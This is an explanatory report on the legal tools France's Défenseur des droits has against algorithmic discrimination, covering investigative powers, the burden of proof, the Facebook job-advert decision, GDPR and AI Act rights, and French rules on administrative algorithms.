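# Legal tools of France's Défenseur des droits against algorithmic discrimination

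## The institution and its powers, from complaint to court

The Défenseur des droits (literally "defender of rights", the Défenseur for short) is an independent French authority that handles complaints about discrimination and public services. The name refers to both the institution and its head. Article 71-1 of the Constitution created the office in 2008, and organic law 2011-333 of 29 March 2011, a special type of statute that supplements the Constitution, gave it its powers. The office replaced four older bodies, including France's first equality body, the Haute autorité de lutte contre les discriminations et pour l'égalité. The head serves a single six-year term, takes no instructions, and can leave early only by resigning or becoming unable to serve. Claire Hédon held the post from 2020 to 2026, and François-Noël Buffet took over in July 2026.

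A brochure by the Défenseur des droits (2024) lists five fields of work: the rights of people who use public services, children's rights, the conduct of police and private security staff, discrimination, and whistleblowers. Discrimination and public services matter most to someone facing an automated decision. A discrimination complaint can target anyone, including an employer, a bank or a ministry. A complaint about a public service can target only an administration or a body with a public-service mission, but it need not involve discrimination. Under an amendment (Journal officiel, *LOI organique n° 2022-400 du 21 mars 2022*, 2022), an engineer or caseworker who reports a biased system from the inside can ask the Défenseur whether they qualify as a whistleblower, and should get an opinion within six months.

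The organic law does not mention algorithms. The powers it grants are general, and the Défenseur applies them to a scoring model in the same way as to a landlord. Parliament's final text is the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi organique relatif au Défenseur des droits* (2011). The amendments of 2016 and 2022 mainly concerned whistleblowers and left the powers of investigation almost unchanged.

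### Direct and indirect discrimination

French law forbids treating people less favourably because of sex, origin, family situation, economic vulnerability and many other characteristics, known as protected grounds. Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground, for example when an employer throws away every application from a woman. It is indirect when a seemingly neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. An employer who sets a minimum height that the job does not require discriminates indirectly, because the rule excludes more women than men.

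*La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, Xenidis's Council of Europe report of December 2025, covers two kinds of algorithmic system. In a rule-based system, people write the criteria, for example by assigning points to an applicant's qualifications. In a learning system, developers fit a model to past data, and the model picks up the correlations in that data. A recruitment tool fitted to a firm's old hiring decisions may favour men because the firm used to. Rule-based systems can also discriminate, since a badly drawn category misclassifies people and the system then repeats the mistake for everyone in it.

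An algorithm can discriminate even when the protected ground is left out of its data. If a score counts part-time work against applicants, it puts women at a disadvantage even without recording sex, because most part-time workers are women. Xenidis calls this discrimination through substitute variables, and thinks it is everywhere. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes* (2020), written in partnership with the data protection authority CNIL, had already pointed to this problem in the scores that banks calculate from a customer's details to judge financial risk.

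### Who can complain

Anyone who believes they have suffered discrimination can complain to the Défenseur (Article 5), free of charge (Article 6). So can an association that fights discrimination or helps its victims, provided it has existed for at least five years and the victim joins the complaint or agrees to it. Members of parliament can refer a question to the Défenseur on their own initiative (Article 7). People who allege discrimination can complain straight away, without first trying to settle the matter with the public service, as other complaints about public services require. The 2016 amendment, included in the working file for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2016-740 DC* (2016), banned retaliation against complainants.

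Under Article 6, a complaint to the Défenseur does not suspend court deadlines, so a benefit claimant who waits for the Défenseur's conclusions before suing may miss the deadline.

Relying on complaints also works poorly against algorithmic discrimination because many victims do not know they are victims. Someone whom a system never shows a job advert has no refusal letter to contest. Article 5 addresses this by letting the Défenseur open a case on its own initiative. Normally it must first notify the person affected, who can object, but Article 8 lifts that condition when the people affected are unidentified or the Défenseur cannot obtain their agreement. This exception is useful when a system sorts thousands of people whom the Défenseur cannot identify or contact individually.

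### Getting hold of the algorithm

The Défenseur first decides whether the facts call for action, and must give reasons for dropping a complaint (Article 24). If it takes up a discrimination case, it helps the complainant put the file together and find the right procedure (Article 27). The institution's head consults a college of eight appointed members and a deputy on any new question about discrimination (Article 15).

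Under Article 18, the Défenseur can then demand explanations from the person or organisation complained of and summon its staff, whom the employer must allow to answer. Under Article 20, it can demand, by reasoned request, any information and documents useful to its work. For an algorithm, these could include the list of variables, the weights, the technical documentation, the results of internal tests and the instructions to staff who read the score.

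The owner of an algorithm would naturally plead secrecy, but Article 20 puts the Défenseur in a strong position. It allows objections on grounds of secrecy only for national defence, state security and foreign policy. Information covered by medical secrecy or lawyer-client confidentiality can be disclosed to the Défenseur only at the express request of the person concerned, except for medical evidence of abuse against minors and people unable to protect themselves. The article has no exception for trade secrets, or for an agency that fears fraudsters will learn how it selects files. The secrecy of a criminal investigation is not a ground for refusal either, although Article 23 requires the Défenseur to get the agreement of the prosecutor or the court before investigating facts already subject to criminal proceedings.

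Article 22 also lets the Défenseur's staff visit premises and question anyone there who may have relevant information. A public authority can object only for serious and compelling reasons of defence or public security, and the Défenseur can then ask an urgent-applications judge (*juge des référés*) to authorise the visit. A private company can object without giving reasons, and the visit then needs permission from the liberties and detention judge. If the matter is urgent or serious, or if someone might destroy or hide documents, that judge can authorise an unannounced visit that the company cannot refuse.

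When an organisation ignores a request for explanations or documents, the Défenseur can serve formal notice with a deadline, then ask the urgent-applications judge to order any measure the judge thinks useful (Article 21). A companion statute, the Journal officiel's *LOI no 2011-334 du 29 mars 2011 relative au Défenseur des droits* (2011), also makes it a crime to unlawfully ignore a summons, withhold information or block access to premises, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €15,000 (Article 12). A convicted company can also be excluded from public contracts (Article 14).

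The Défenseur can therefore legally access almost any information, but making sense of it is harder. Xenidis notes that complex learning systems often work as black boxes, and no article of the organic law expressly obliges a company to run tests on its model for the Défenseur. The institution can seek expertise elsewhere by asking ministers to send in their inspectorates (Article 18), requesting a study from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, or the Cour des comptes, the public audit court (Article 19), or turning to outside researchers.

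### What can follow a finding

The mildest outcome is mediation (Article 26). With narrow exceptions, nobody can use the parties' statements in mediation in a later civil or administrative case without their consent. This may encourage a company to explain its system candidly, but it leaves the complainant without evidence for court. The Défenseur can also send a reminder of the law, a letter stating the rule the recipient must follow. The organic law has no separate article on these reminders, which fall under the general power to recommend.

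The Défenseur's main power, under Article 25, is to recommend whatever it thinks will protect the injured person's rights, resolve the difficulty or stop it from happening again. It can also recommend a fair settlement where strictly applying the rules gives an unfair result. For an algorithm, it can recommend measures that go well beyond the individual case, such as dropping a variable or testing the results by sex. The Défenseur sets a deadline by which the recipient must report what it has done, but Article 25 does not oblige the recipient to follow the recommendation.

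If no answer comes, or the answer shows that nothing has changed, the Défenseur can issue an injunction, which is not a court order, with a new deadline. If the injunction is not followed, the only sanction in Article 25 is a special report, which the Défenseur publishes with the other side's reply if there is one. Article 36 also lets it publish any opinion, recommendation or decision earlier, once it has informed the organisation concerned.

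The Défenseur can also call on those who hold binding powers to act. It can recommend that a regulator suspend or punish a licensed business where the Défenseur has found discrimination (Article 30), and propose changes to statutes and regulations (Article 32).

The Défenseur can secure a payment only with the parties' consent. Article 28 lets it propose a civil settlement between the two sides. If the facts amount to the criminal offence of discrimination and no prosecution has begun, it can also propose a criminal settlement. The offender then pays up to €3,000, or €15,000 for a company, compensates the victim where appropriate, and may have to publish a notice. The offender must accept the settlement, as must the victim where it concerns them, and the prosecutor must approve it. If the offender refuses or fails to carry it out, the Défenseur can itself bring the case before the criminal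 court. For a large platform, €15,000 is a trivial sum, and the criminal offence requires intent, which is hard to find when the discrimination is a statistical side effect of a model.

Finally, Article 33 lets the Défenseur submit observations in court, which are written or oral opinions in a pending case to which it is not a party. Civil, administrative and criminal courts can invite observations, and they must hear the Défenseur if it asks to be heard. The judge remains free to disagree. Observations may still be the most useful tool for someone challenging an algorithm's decision, because the Défenseur can use powers that an individual litigant lacks to obtain documents, and can present its analysis of them to the judge. The French legal article *Garanties juridictionnelles et non juridictionnelles au défi de l'effectivité des droits* describes independent authorities of this type as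 "collaborators" of the courts.

The Défenseur cannot use these tools to annul a decision, fine an offender who does not consent, award damages or order anyone to switch off a system. It also cannot question a court's judgment.

### The CNIL next door

The CNIL, by contrast, can impose fines. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, so it examines whether an organisation may process data in a given way, while the Défenseur examines whether the result treats people unequally. One scoring system can raise both questions, so the law links the two bodies. Under Article 1 of the companion statute, the Défenseur or a representative sits on the CNIL with an advisory vote, and under Article 9 of the organic law, the Défenseur can forward complaints to the CNIL with comments.

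The CNIL can also bring cases to the attention of the Défenseur des droits. The institution's *Bilan de mandat* (2026), its review of Hédon's term, describes how the CNIL's president alerted her to the situation of a "click worker", someone paid by online platforms for small digital tasks. Her staff called in researchers who study digital labour, including a group from the national research centre CNRS. Hédon then sent recommendations to a platform whose way of working seemed likely to treat people differently by nationality, origin, place of residence and bank account location, which she regarded as prohibited discrimination. The case is a good example of what the institution can do with outside technical help, though it began with a tip from another regulator.

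### Six years in figures

Between 2020 and 2026, the Défenseur issued more than 1,500 formal decisions, about 1,300 of which included recommendations. It presented observations 800 times before French courts and 31 times before European ones, and took up 86 cases on its own initiative. These categories overlap because one decision can contain both recommendations and observations.

The institution received 815,885 complaints and requests for information or guidance over the same period, so about two in every thousand led to a formal decision. Hédon expected complaints to approach 200,000 in 2026 alone, twice the number when she took office. Someone who complains about an automated refusal may therefore not get a full investigation.

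The review's headline figures do not count complaints about algorithms separately. They also omit how often recipients follow the institution's recommendations and how often courts agree with its observations, the two rates that would best measure its influence. The first rate should be possible to calculate, because Article 25 obliges recipients to report back.

The review instead gives examples, and an institution summing up its own record will pick the good ones. Two are close to algorithmic discrimination, though they concern faulty software. After complaints about Arpège, a program that processes sick-leave payments, Hédon persuaded the national health insurance fund not to extend the trial to the whole country. In the litigation over the online platform for foreigners' residence permits, the Conseil d'État itself asked for the Défenseur's observations. In May 2026, it ordered the minister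 to correct structural failures that Hédon had been criticising since 2020. The Défenseur's work supported this change, but it came from a binding court order. The CNAF case tests the same method on an actual scoring system, which selects benefit recipients for checks.

### Two additions from the European Union

In 2024 the EU adopted two directives, 2024/1499 and 2024/1500, on minimum standards for equality bodies such as the Défenseur. Xenidis describes their purpose as strengthening the role and capacities of these bodies. The directives let each country decide whether an equality body's findings are binding, so they do not by themselves make the Défenseur's recommendations binding. Member states had until June 2026 to write the directives into national law. In 2025 Hédon asked the Conseil d'État to study how France should do so. It is uncertain whether France has since finished.

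The other addition is Article 77 of the EU's 2024 AI Act. It gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation on AI systems, including the "high-risk" ones used in fields such as hiring, education and essential public services. Recital 157 (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) counts equality bodies among these bodies. Each country had to publish a list of its bodies by 2 November 2024. *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported in May 2025 that only those two countries had missed the deadline, which implies that France had its list. The Défenseur plainly fits the description in Article 77, but it is less certain that the French list names it.

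The EU has since rewritten the article. Under the 2024 version, a rights body requested the documents itself and informed the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems. The amending text of June 2026, *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689* (Parlement européen et Conseil de l'Union européenne, 2026), requires the body to send its request to that regulator. The regulator must hand over the material and, where necessary, obtain it from the provider or user of the system. The EU published the text as *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026). In a draft French scheme of September 2025, the DGCCRF (2025), the state's consumer protection directorate, gave the regulator's role to the CNIL for employment, education other than vocational training, and most essential services. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for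 AI systems built into very large online platforms, so requests about those would presumably go to that office.

The indirect route to documents takes little away from the Défenseur, because the new Article 77 leaves its existing powers intact and it can still demand documents directly under the organic law. The main gain is access to technical tests. If the documents do not settle whether a high-risk system has infringed someone's rights, the Défenseur could ask the regulator to organise tests and could be closely involved in them, according to *Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights and cooperation with market surveillance authorities* on the website RGPD. The organic law has no provision this specific.

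For now there is little documentation to request. The duties that will produce most of it were due to start in August 2026 for systems used in fields such as hiring and benefits, but now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their owners significantly change the design, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

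## How discrimination by an algorithm is proved

People who suffer discrimination rarely hold the evidence of it. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) cites a survey in which only 4% of people who had faced discrimination while looking for work had contacted a lawyer, an association or the Défenseur, filed a complaint or gone to court. Fear of lacking proof was one reason the others had not. Algorithms make proof harder because a rejected applicant cannot see how the program treated anyone else. French discrimination law applies the same rules of evidence to algorithms as to other cases. Its general rule, the shift of the burden of proof, helps claimants who can see a result but not its cause.

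### The shift of the burden of proof

Normally, whoever alleges a fact in court must prove it. In a discrimination case, the claimant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination. The defendant must then prove that objective reasons unrelated to discrimination explain the decision. If the defendant stays silent or gives a poor explanation, the claimant wins, even though nobody has established what happened inside the company or its software.

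Suppose a haulage firm's screening program shortlists 60 of 200 male applicants and 20 of 200 female applicants. A rejected woman could present these figures, and a judge could presume indirect discrimination from them. The firm could try to disprove it, for example by showing that most of the women lacked the lorry licence the job requires. It could also accept that women were at a disadvantage and try to justify the practice. If the program marks down career breaks, the firm might argue that it wants drivers with recent experience, which is a legitimate aim. It would still have to show that penalising breaks is an appropriate and necessary way to find them, which would be hard if a short refresher course worked just as well.

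The rule appears in several French and EU texts:

| Text | Article on proof | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Law 2008-496 of 27 May 2008 | 4 | Discrimination in general |
| Labour Code | L.1134-1 | Job applicants, trainees and employees |
| Directive 2000/43 | 8 | Racial and ethnic origin, at work and elsewhere |
| Directive 2000/78 | 10 | Religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, at work |
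| Directive 2004/113 | 9 | Sex, in access to goods and services |
| Directive 2006/54 | 19 | Sex, at work |

Article 1 of the 2008 law defines direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination includes practices that are merely likely to cause a particular disadvantage, so a claimant does not have to count the people already harmed. Under the Labour Code, the judge can order any investigation that seems useful, which could include asking an expert to examine a model.

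The administrative courts, which hear cases against public bodies, developed their own version in *Perreux*, a Conseil d'État judgment of 30 October 2009. A magistrate believed the justice ministry had passed her over for a post at the national school for judges because of her trade union activity. The Conseil d'État held that she had to submit facts suggesting discrimination, and that the ministry then had to produce evidence of objective reasons for its decision. A judge who is still in doubt must order further inquiries. The magistrate's facts, supported by an opinion from the equality body that the Défenseur later replaced, were enough to raise the presumption, but she lost because the ministry convinced the court that it had chosen the other candidate on merit.

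None of this applies in the criminal courts. Defendants there are presumed innocent, so the prosecution must prove the whole offence, including the intent to discriminate. The Criminal Code does accept evidence from people who applied for a job or a flat only to expose discrimination. But proving intent remains the obstacle, so the civil and administrative courts are far more promising for cases about algorithms.

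### What opacity does to a case

The EU Court of Justice dealt with opaque decisions long before machine learning became common. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and employees could not tell how it had calculated them. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise the women could not have proved discrimination, because they could not compare themselves with a man on any component of pay.

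The claimants in *Kelly* (2011) and *Meister* (2012) did not have even the averages. University College Dublin had refused Patrick Kelly a place on a master's course. He thought it had admitted less qualified women and wanted to see the other candidates' files. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job that matched her qualifications. The German company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. In both cases the Court held that claimants have no general right to the other side's information. But it added in *Kelly* that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the rules on proof. In *Meister* it said that a complete refusal can be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination. The national court could consider the refusal together with Meister's suitable qualifications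 and the two rejections without an interview.

Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows a person with a legitimate reason to ask a judge to order the preservation or disclosure of evidence before any trial begins. In March 2023 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, upheld an order giving a woman the payslips of eight male colleagues so she could compare their pay with hers. A rejected applicant could try to obtain a program's selection rates for men and women in the same way.

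A company under investigation by the Défenseur may also choose to stay silent. Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz (2026), in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, write that the Défenseur may notify the prosecutor when someone refuses to answer a summons, but treats a refusal to answer a particular question as an exercise of the right to silence. If the case later reaches a civil court, *Meister* suggests that the silence could still count against the company.

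These rulings all involved organisations that presumably knew their own reasons, but the owner of a complex learning model may not know why it ranked one person above another. The reasoning in *Danfoss* fits this situation well because it depends on what the claimant can find out, and an applicant assessed by an opaque model is no better placed than the Danish employees. Once a disparity has shifted the burden of proof, an owner who cannot explain the model has trouble discharging it. However, the *Danfoss* claimants also needed average pay figures, which colleagues and their union could gather. Rejected applicants usually do not know one another, and users of a social network do not know which adverts other people see.

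*Meister* applies less closely here, because an owner who honestly answers that nobody can trace a particular score has not refused to disclose anything. But the owner probably has other useful material, such as the list of variables or the results by sex, and withholding that would look much more like what the German company did. A company that never measured its results by sex would have no such results to disclose. The three judgments do not settle whether a court can hold this failure against it, though it would be odd if companies could protect themselves by not measuring.

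A model's owner can defend it by comparing outcomes for real groups of men and women and showing that there is no disadvantage, without having to explain the model's inner workings. Changing the sex on a test application and running it again is less convincing. This test detects a model that uses sex directly but misses one that penalises part-time work, because the part-time work stays in the application.

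### Tests, statistics and insiders

Reading an algorithm's code may not be enough to prove discrimination, as the Défenseur and the CNIL explained in a 2020 report. Bias can enter when people decide what a system is for, write it or maintain it. Biased data and proxies can also cause discrimination even when none of the variables is a forbidden criterion. Claimants therefore often have to argue from the system's results.

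Researchers already test human recruiters for discrimination by sending out comparable applications that differ in, for example, the origin suggested by the name. The Défenseur des droits cites one such study, MELODI, which covered Rouen and other areas and found that applicants of North African origin suffered a relative penalty of 30 to 40%. An investigator can test a recruitment algorithm in much the same way. To test an advertising system, the investigator submits adverts and records who sees them.

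Outside researchers can also examine the system itself, as they did in the case of the online "click workers" mentioned earlier. They found that the platform's opaque certification and rating system could make workers lose points, and therefore income. The Défenseur concluded in decision 2025-086 that this created a risk of indirect discrimination based on economic vulnerability. The cautious word "risk" suits this evidence, which shows how the system works but does not measure a gap between two groups.

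Statistics cannot prove discrimination when the groups are too small or the records too sparse. In a 2025 case that did not involve an algorithm, a babysitting agency had sidelined and then dismissed a man it had hired at 53. The Défenseur found age and sex discrimination but could not establish whether the two had combined against older men in particular, because the agency's staff data did not allow the comparison. The same problem would arise with a model that produces acceptable results on average for women and for older people but poor results for older women.

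Claimants may find it easier to pool their evidence in future. A ruling discussed in the Défenseur's annual report confirmed that the shift in the burden of proof applies to group actions, and that judges must consider the claimants' facts together instead of dismissing them one at a time. A law of 30 April 2025 also allowed more associations to bring such actions. Both should help when a single model has affected thousands of people and each has only a small piece of the evidence.

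Insiders can supply evidence that tests cannot, such as the instructions given to developers. In October 2026, former employees of a recruitment-software firm in Alsace made allegations against the firm, which denies them. Such testimony would need support from documents or tests, but it can show an investigator where to look.

### Facebook's job adverts

The Défenseur's 2025 decision on Facebook relied heavily on test adverts. Global Witness, a British campaign organisation, placed adverts for real jobs on the platform in 2022 and 2023. It ran the tests in France, the Netherlands, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by the US broadcaster KVIA. Facebook requires advertisers to choose an objective for each campaign. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Facebook showed the adverts to the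 people it considered most likely to click under the objective Global Witness used.

In France, women made up 94% of the audience for an early-childhood job advert, and men made up 85% of the audience for a pilot job advert. In all the countries tested combined, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6% for jobs such as preschool teacher, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*.

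Global Witness and two French women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, complained to the Défenseur. In decision 2025-182 of 10 October 2025, Claire Hédon considered that the test results, read alongside research on algorithmic discrimination, raised a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex. Men and women were each less likely to see adverts for jobs mostly done by the other sex. Women could lose more if the jobs they did not see paid better.

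Hédon classified the discrimination as indirect, but the decision, as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, describes a system that "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", which sounds like direct discrimination. The indirect label makes sense if the practice at issue is the seemingly neutral rule of showing an advert to the people most likely to click on it. This classification leaves Meta, Facebook's owner, more room to defend itself, because a defendant can try to justify indirect discrimination, while EU law allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination by sex.

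Meta rejected the decision in early November 2025. A spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." Meta had previously pointed out that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. That restriction does not resolve the complaint, which is about what Facebook does after the advertiser has made its choices.

### Do users' own habits explain the skew?

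Meta's best defence is that its system responds to users' preferences. In response to a similar British complaint, a Facebook spokesperson told Global Witness that the system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". If men click on mechanic adverts much more often than women, a system built to obtain clicks will show those adverts mostly to men. Facebook would then only be passing on a skew that already exists in society.

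This defence fails if it relies only on the make-up of Facebook's audience, which cannot explain why two adverts lean in opposite directions. In an earlier German test, described in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, Facebook showed an advert for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women (7% women). An advert for childcare workers, run at the same time, reached 258 men and 6,456 women (96% women). If Facebook had simply drawn both audiences from the same pool of users, the two percentages would have been roughly equal.

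Differences in qualifications do not fully explain why men and women see different job ads either. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes a study by researchers at the University of Southern California, who advertised pairs of jobs that required the same qualifications, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook still showed the two ads to different proportions of men and women. The results do not rule out that women are more interested in one employer than the other.

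An experiment published in 2019 by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues comes closer to separating Facebook's predictions from users' reactions. They made the images in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that software could read them but people could not see them. Facebook still steered the adverts towards men or women according to the hidden image. Since viewers could not react to the hidden images, the skew came from Facebook's prediction of how they would react. But the system may well have learned that prediction from real clicks on earlier adverts, so the experiment does not show that users' habits are irrelevant.

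The legal reply is stronger than the statistical one because indirect discrimination concerns a practice's effects, however they arose. A woman who wants to be a mechanic may never see the advert because other women did not click on similar ones. She cannot click on an advert that Facebook does not show her, so the data may keep confirming the original prediction. To escape liability, Meta would have to argue that showing people relevant adverts is a legitimate aim and that this degree of skew is necessary to achieve it.

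Meta would struggle to prove necessity, because it has already promised to use a less skewed method in the United States. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes the Variance Reduction System, which Meta agreed to use for housing, employment and credit adverts after the US Department of Justice sued it. The system compares the people who actually see an advert with everyone eligible to see it. If men are over-represented, it changes Facebook's bids in the advertising auction to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. Meta could reply that the method makes adverts less relevant or more expensive, but it would need figures to support this. Only Meta has the full data on how men and women respond to job adverts, and the shift of the burden of proof is meant to correct this kind of imbalance.

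The Dutch equality body had reached the same conclusion about the same system on 18 February 2025. It found that the Global Witness tests were enough to presume indirect discrimination and that Meta, which acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm, had not rebutted the presumption. It also held that Meta should have monitored and corrected the algorithm, so it treated a failure to check for stereotyping as a fault in itself.

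Hédon recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take the measures needed to make the delivery of job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave them three months. She did not prescribe a technical method. The deadline passed in early 2026. The Défenseur's annual report, published that April, does not name the platform, and its account of the case ends with the recommendation. It remains unclear whether Meta has changed how it delivers job adverts in France. If the complainants took Meta to a French civil court, they could present the same tests and the Défenseur's analysis of them. The judge could reject both, but if they persuaded the judge to presume discrimination, Meta would have to explain or justify the skew before a court that can award damages.

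## What people may know about an automated decision, and when they may refuse it

A student rejected by a university has a decision to question, unlike someone who never saw a job advert. French law lets people ask how an algorithm contributed to such a decision without first showing any sign of discrimination. The 2016 Digital Republic Act applies to administrations, and the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that uses personal data. The GDPR also sometimes forbids leaving the decision to software.

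### What an administration must disclose

The 2016 act added its duties to the code on relations between the public and the administration. They apply whenever an administration uses an algorithm to make, or help make, a decision about a particular person or company. The Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) defines "algorithm" broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that calculates a benefit from fixed criteria. Under Article L.311-3-1, the decision must carry a notice saying that the administration used an algorithm and that the recipient can ask for details.

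If the recipient asks, the administration must explain four things in an intelligible form:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters, and any weights, applied to the person's case;
- the operations it performed.

If a town allocates nursery places by points, a mother whose child was turned down could learn that the admissions panel followed the points except in emergencies, and that the income figure came from her tax return. She could also learn that she got 20 points for working full-time and none for having an older child at the same nursery, which would be a mistake if her older child does go there.

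The four items concern only her own file, so she still does not know how the program treats single mothers in general. Discrimination usually shows only across many files. Two other duties help associations and researchers examine the whole system. Under Article L.312-1-3, administrations with more than 50 staff must publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. Source code also counts as an administrative document, so anyone can request it.

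The exceptions are wide. An administration can withhold information whose release would endanger public safety, the security of its computer systems or the search for offences, and this last exception is especially important in the CNAF case. Intellectual property can also prevent disclosure. The Conseil d'État requires an administration to get the owner's consent before releasing a document that belongs to someone else, so a town that buys its software may be unable to release the code. Privacy can justify a refusal too. The Cada, the commission that advises on access to administrative documents, opposed releasing the trained model that the Cour de cassation uses to remove names from published judgments, because someone might use it to recover the names.

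The Cada's opinions do not bind administrations, so an applicant may still have to go to the administrative court. Unlike members of the public, the Défenseur can bypass most of these obstacles by using its own right to documents.

The law sets almost no penalties for failing to inform people about automated decisions. Under Article 47 of the 1978 data protection act, a solely automated administrative decision is void if it lacks the required notice, but this probably does not apply to a decision in which an official took part. An administration that fails to publish its rules faces no sanction, and the Défenseur des droits cites observers who say that, with a few exceptions, this duty is not followed in practice.

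Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of the volunteer group Observatoire des algorithmes publics, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in March 2026 that administrations publish very little about the algorithms they buy, build or use, and even less about how they evaluate them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026). Seventy volunteers had compiled the 2025 edition of her group's inventory. Pénicaud did not give a compliance rate, which would be hard to calculate without a full list of the algorithms in use. Hédon had asked the government in 2024 for a national census of algorithms and a penalty for failing to publish.

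Hédon noted that officials sometimes fail to recognise a request for an explanation when it does not cite the right legal article, and she recommended model letters. Associations now offer practical tools for such requests on the website Espace de droits, mainly for people who deal with the benefit offices and the employment service.

### When the GDPR forbids a solely automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions made without human involvement. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice explained that Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing (including profiling), and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

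SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends the score to banks. The Court held that the score is itself a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally decides whether to lend. Otherwise Article 22 would not cover the step that determined the outcome. The Court also read the article as a prohibition, so a person does not have to object before it applies.

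An organisation may still automate a decision entirely if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin and trade union membership.

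People subject to such a decision can also demand meaningful information about its logic. The Court explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that a longer history at the same address would have got her the contract. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to information.

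The French code requires disclosure of the weights themselves, while the Court, in interpreting the GDPR, is more concerned that the person understands the outcome. The code also applies when an official took part in the decision, whereas the GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic essentially depends on full automation. *SCHUFA* does make full automation easier to establish.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would list the cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. It is unclear whether the GDPR proposal has become law. The AI Act amendments adopted in June 2026 came from a separate proposal and did not change Article 22. The GDPR proposal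 would keep the exception that French administrations rely on, which covers decisions authorised by national law.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, even if a human was also involved. This right was due to apply from August 2026, but will probably have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027.

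### The French exception for administrations

France banned solely automated administrative decisions in 1978. Forty years later, the government argued that the ban made no sense for mass decisions governed by precise rules, such as calculating income tax, and parliament created the exception now found in Article 47. An administration may make solely automated decisions if it gives the notice and explanations described above, keeps control of the system, and uses no sensitive data. A human must handle any administrative appeal.

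The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the exception in June 2018 but limited it. Because an administration must be able to explain to each person, in detail, how the system processed their data, it cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the control and approval of whoever is responsible for it. A machine-learning model fitted once to past data, checked and then frozen would still seem to be allowed, but one that adjusts itself after every new case would not.

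Hédon thought the limit might also apply to decisions that officials help take. The code requires administrations to disclose the weights applied to a person's case even for these decisions. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell, whom the Défenseur des droits cites, thinks explanation techniques can only approximate these weights for a learning model. If so, an administration that relies on such a model may be unable to comply with the law, even when its staff take part in the decision. Hédon asked the government to determine which systems administrations can lawfully use.

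The ban on sensitive data offers less protection against discrimination than it seems to, because some protected grounds, such as sex, family situation and economic vulnerability, are not sensitive data. Austria's employment agency developed a score that predicted a jobseeker's chances of finding work. It gave a negative weight to women, disabled people and people over 30, and counted children against women but not against men. The French ban would probably have covered the disability variable, as health data. It would not have covered the others, so anyone challenging them would have had to rely on discrimination law.

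### Parcoursup

Parcoursup is the national platform for admission to the first year of higher education. It had a record 1,046,000 candidates in 2026, according to LaLIST's *Rapport : Parcoursup 2026* (2026). Candidates enter their choices, and a committee for each course ranks its applicants, often with the help of a local algorithm. The platform's national algorithm then combines the rankings with the candidates' choices and sends out offers.

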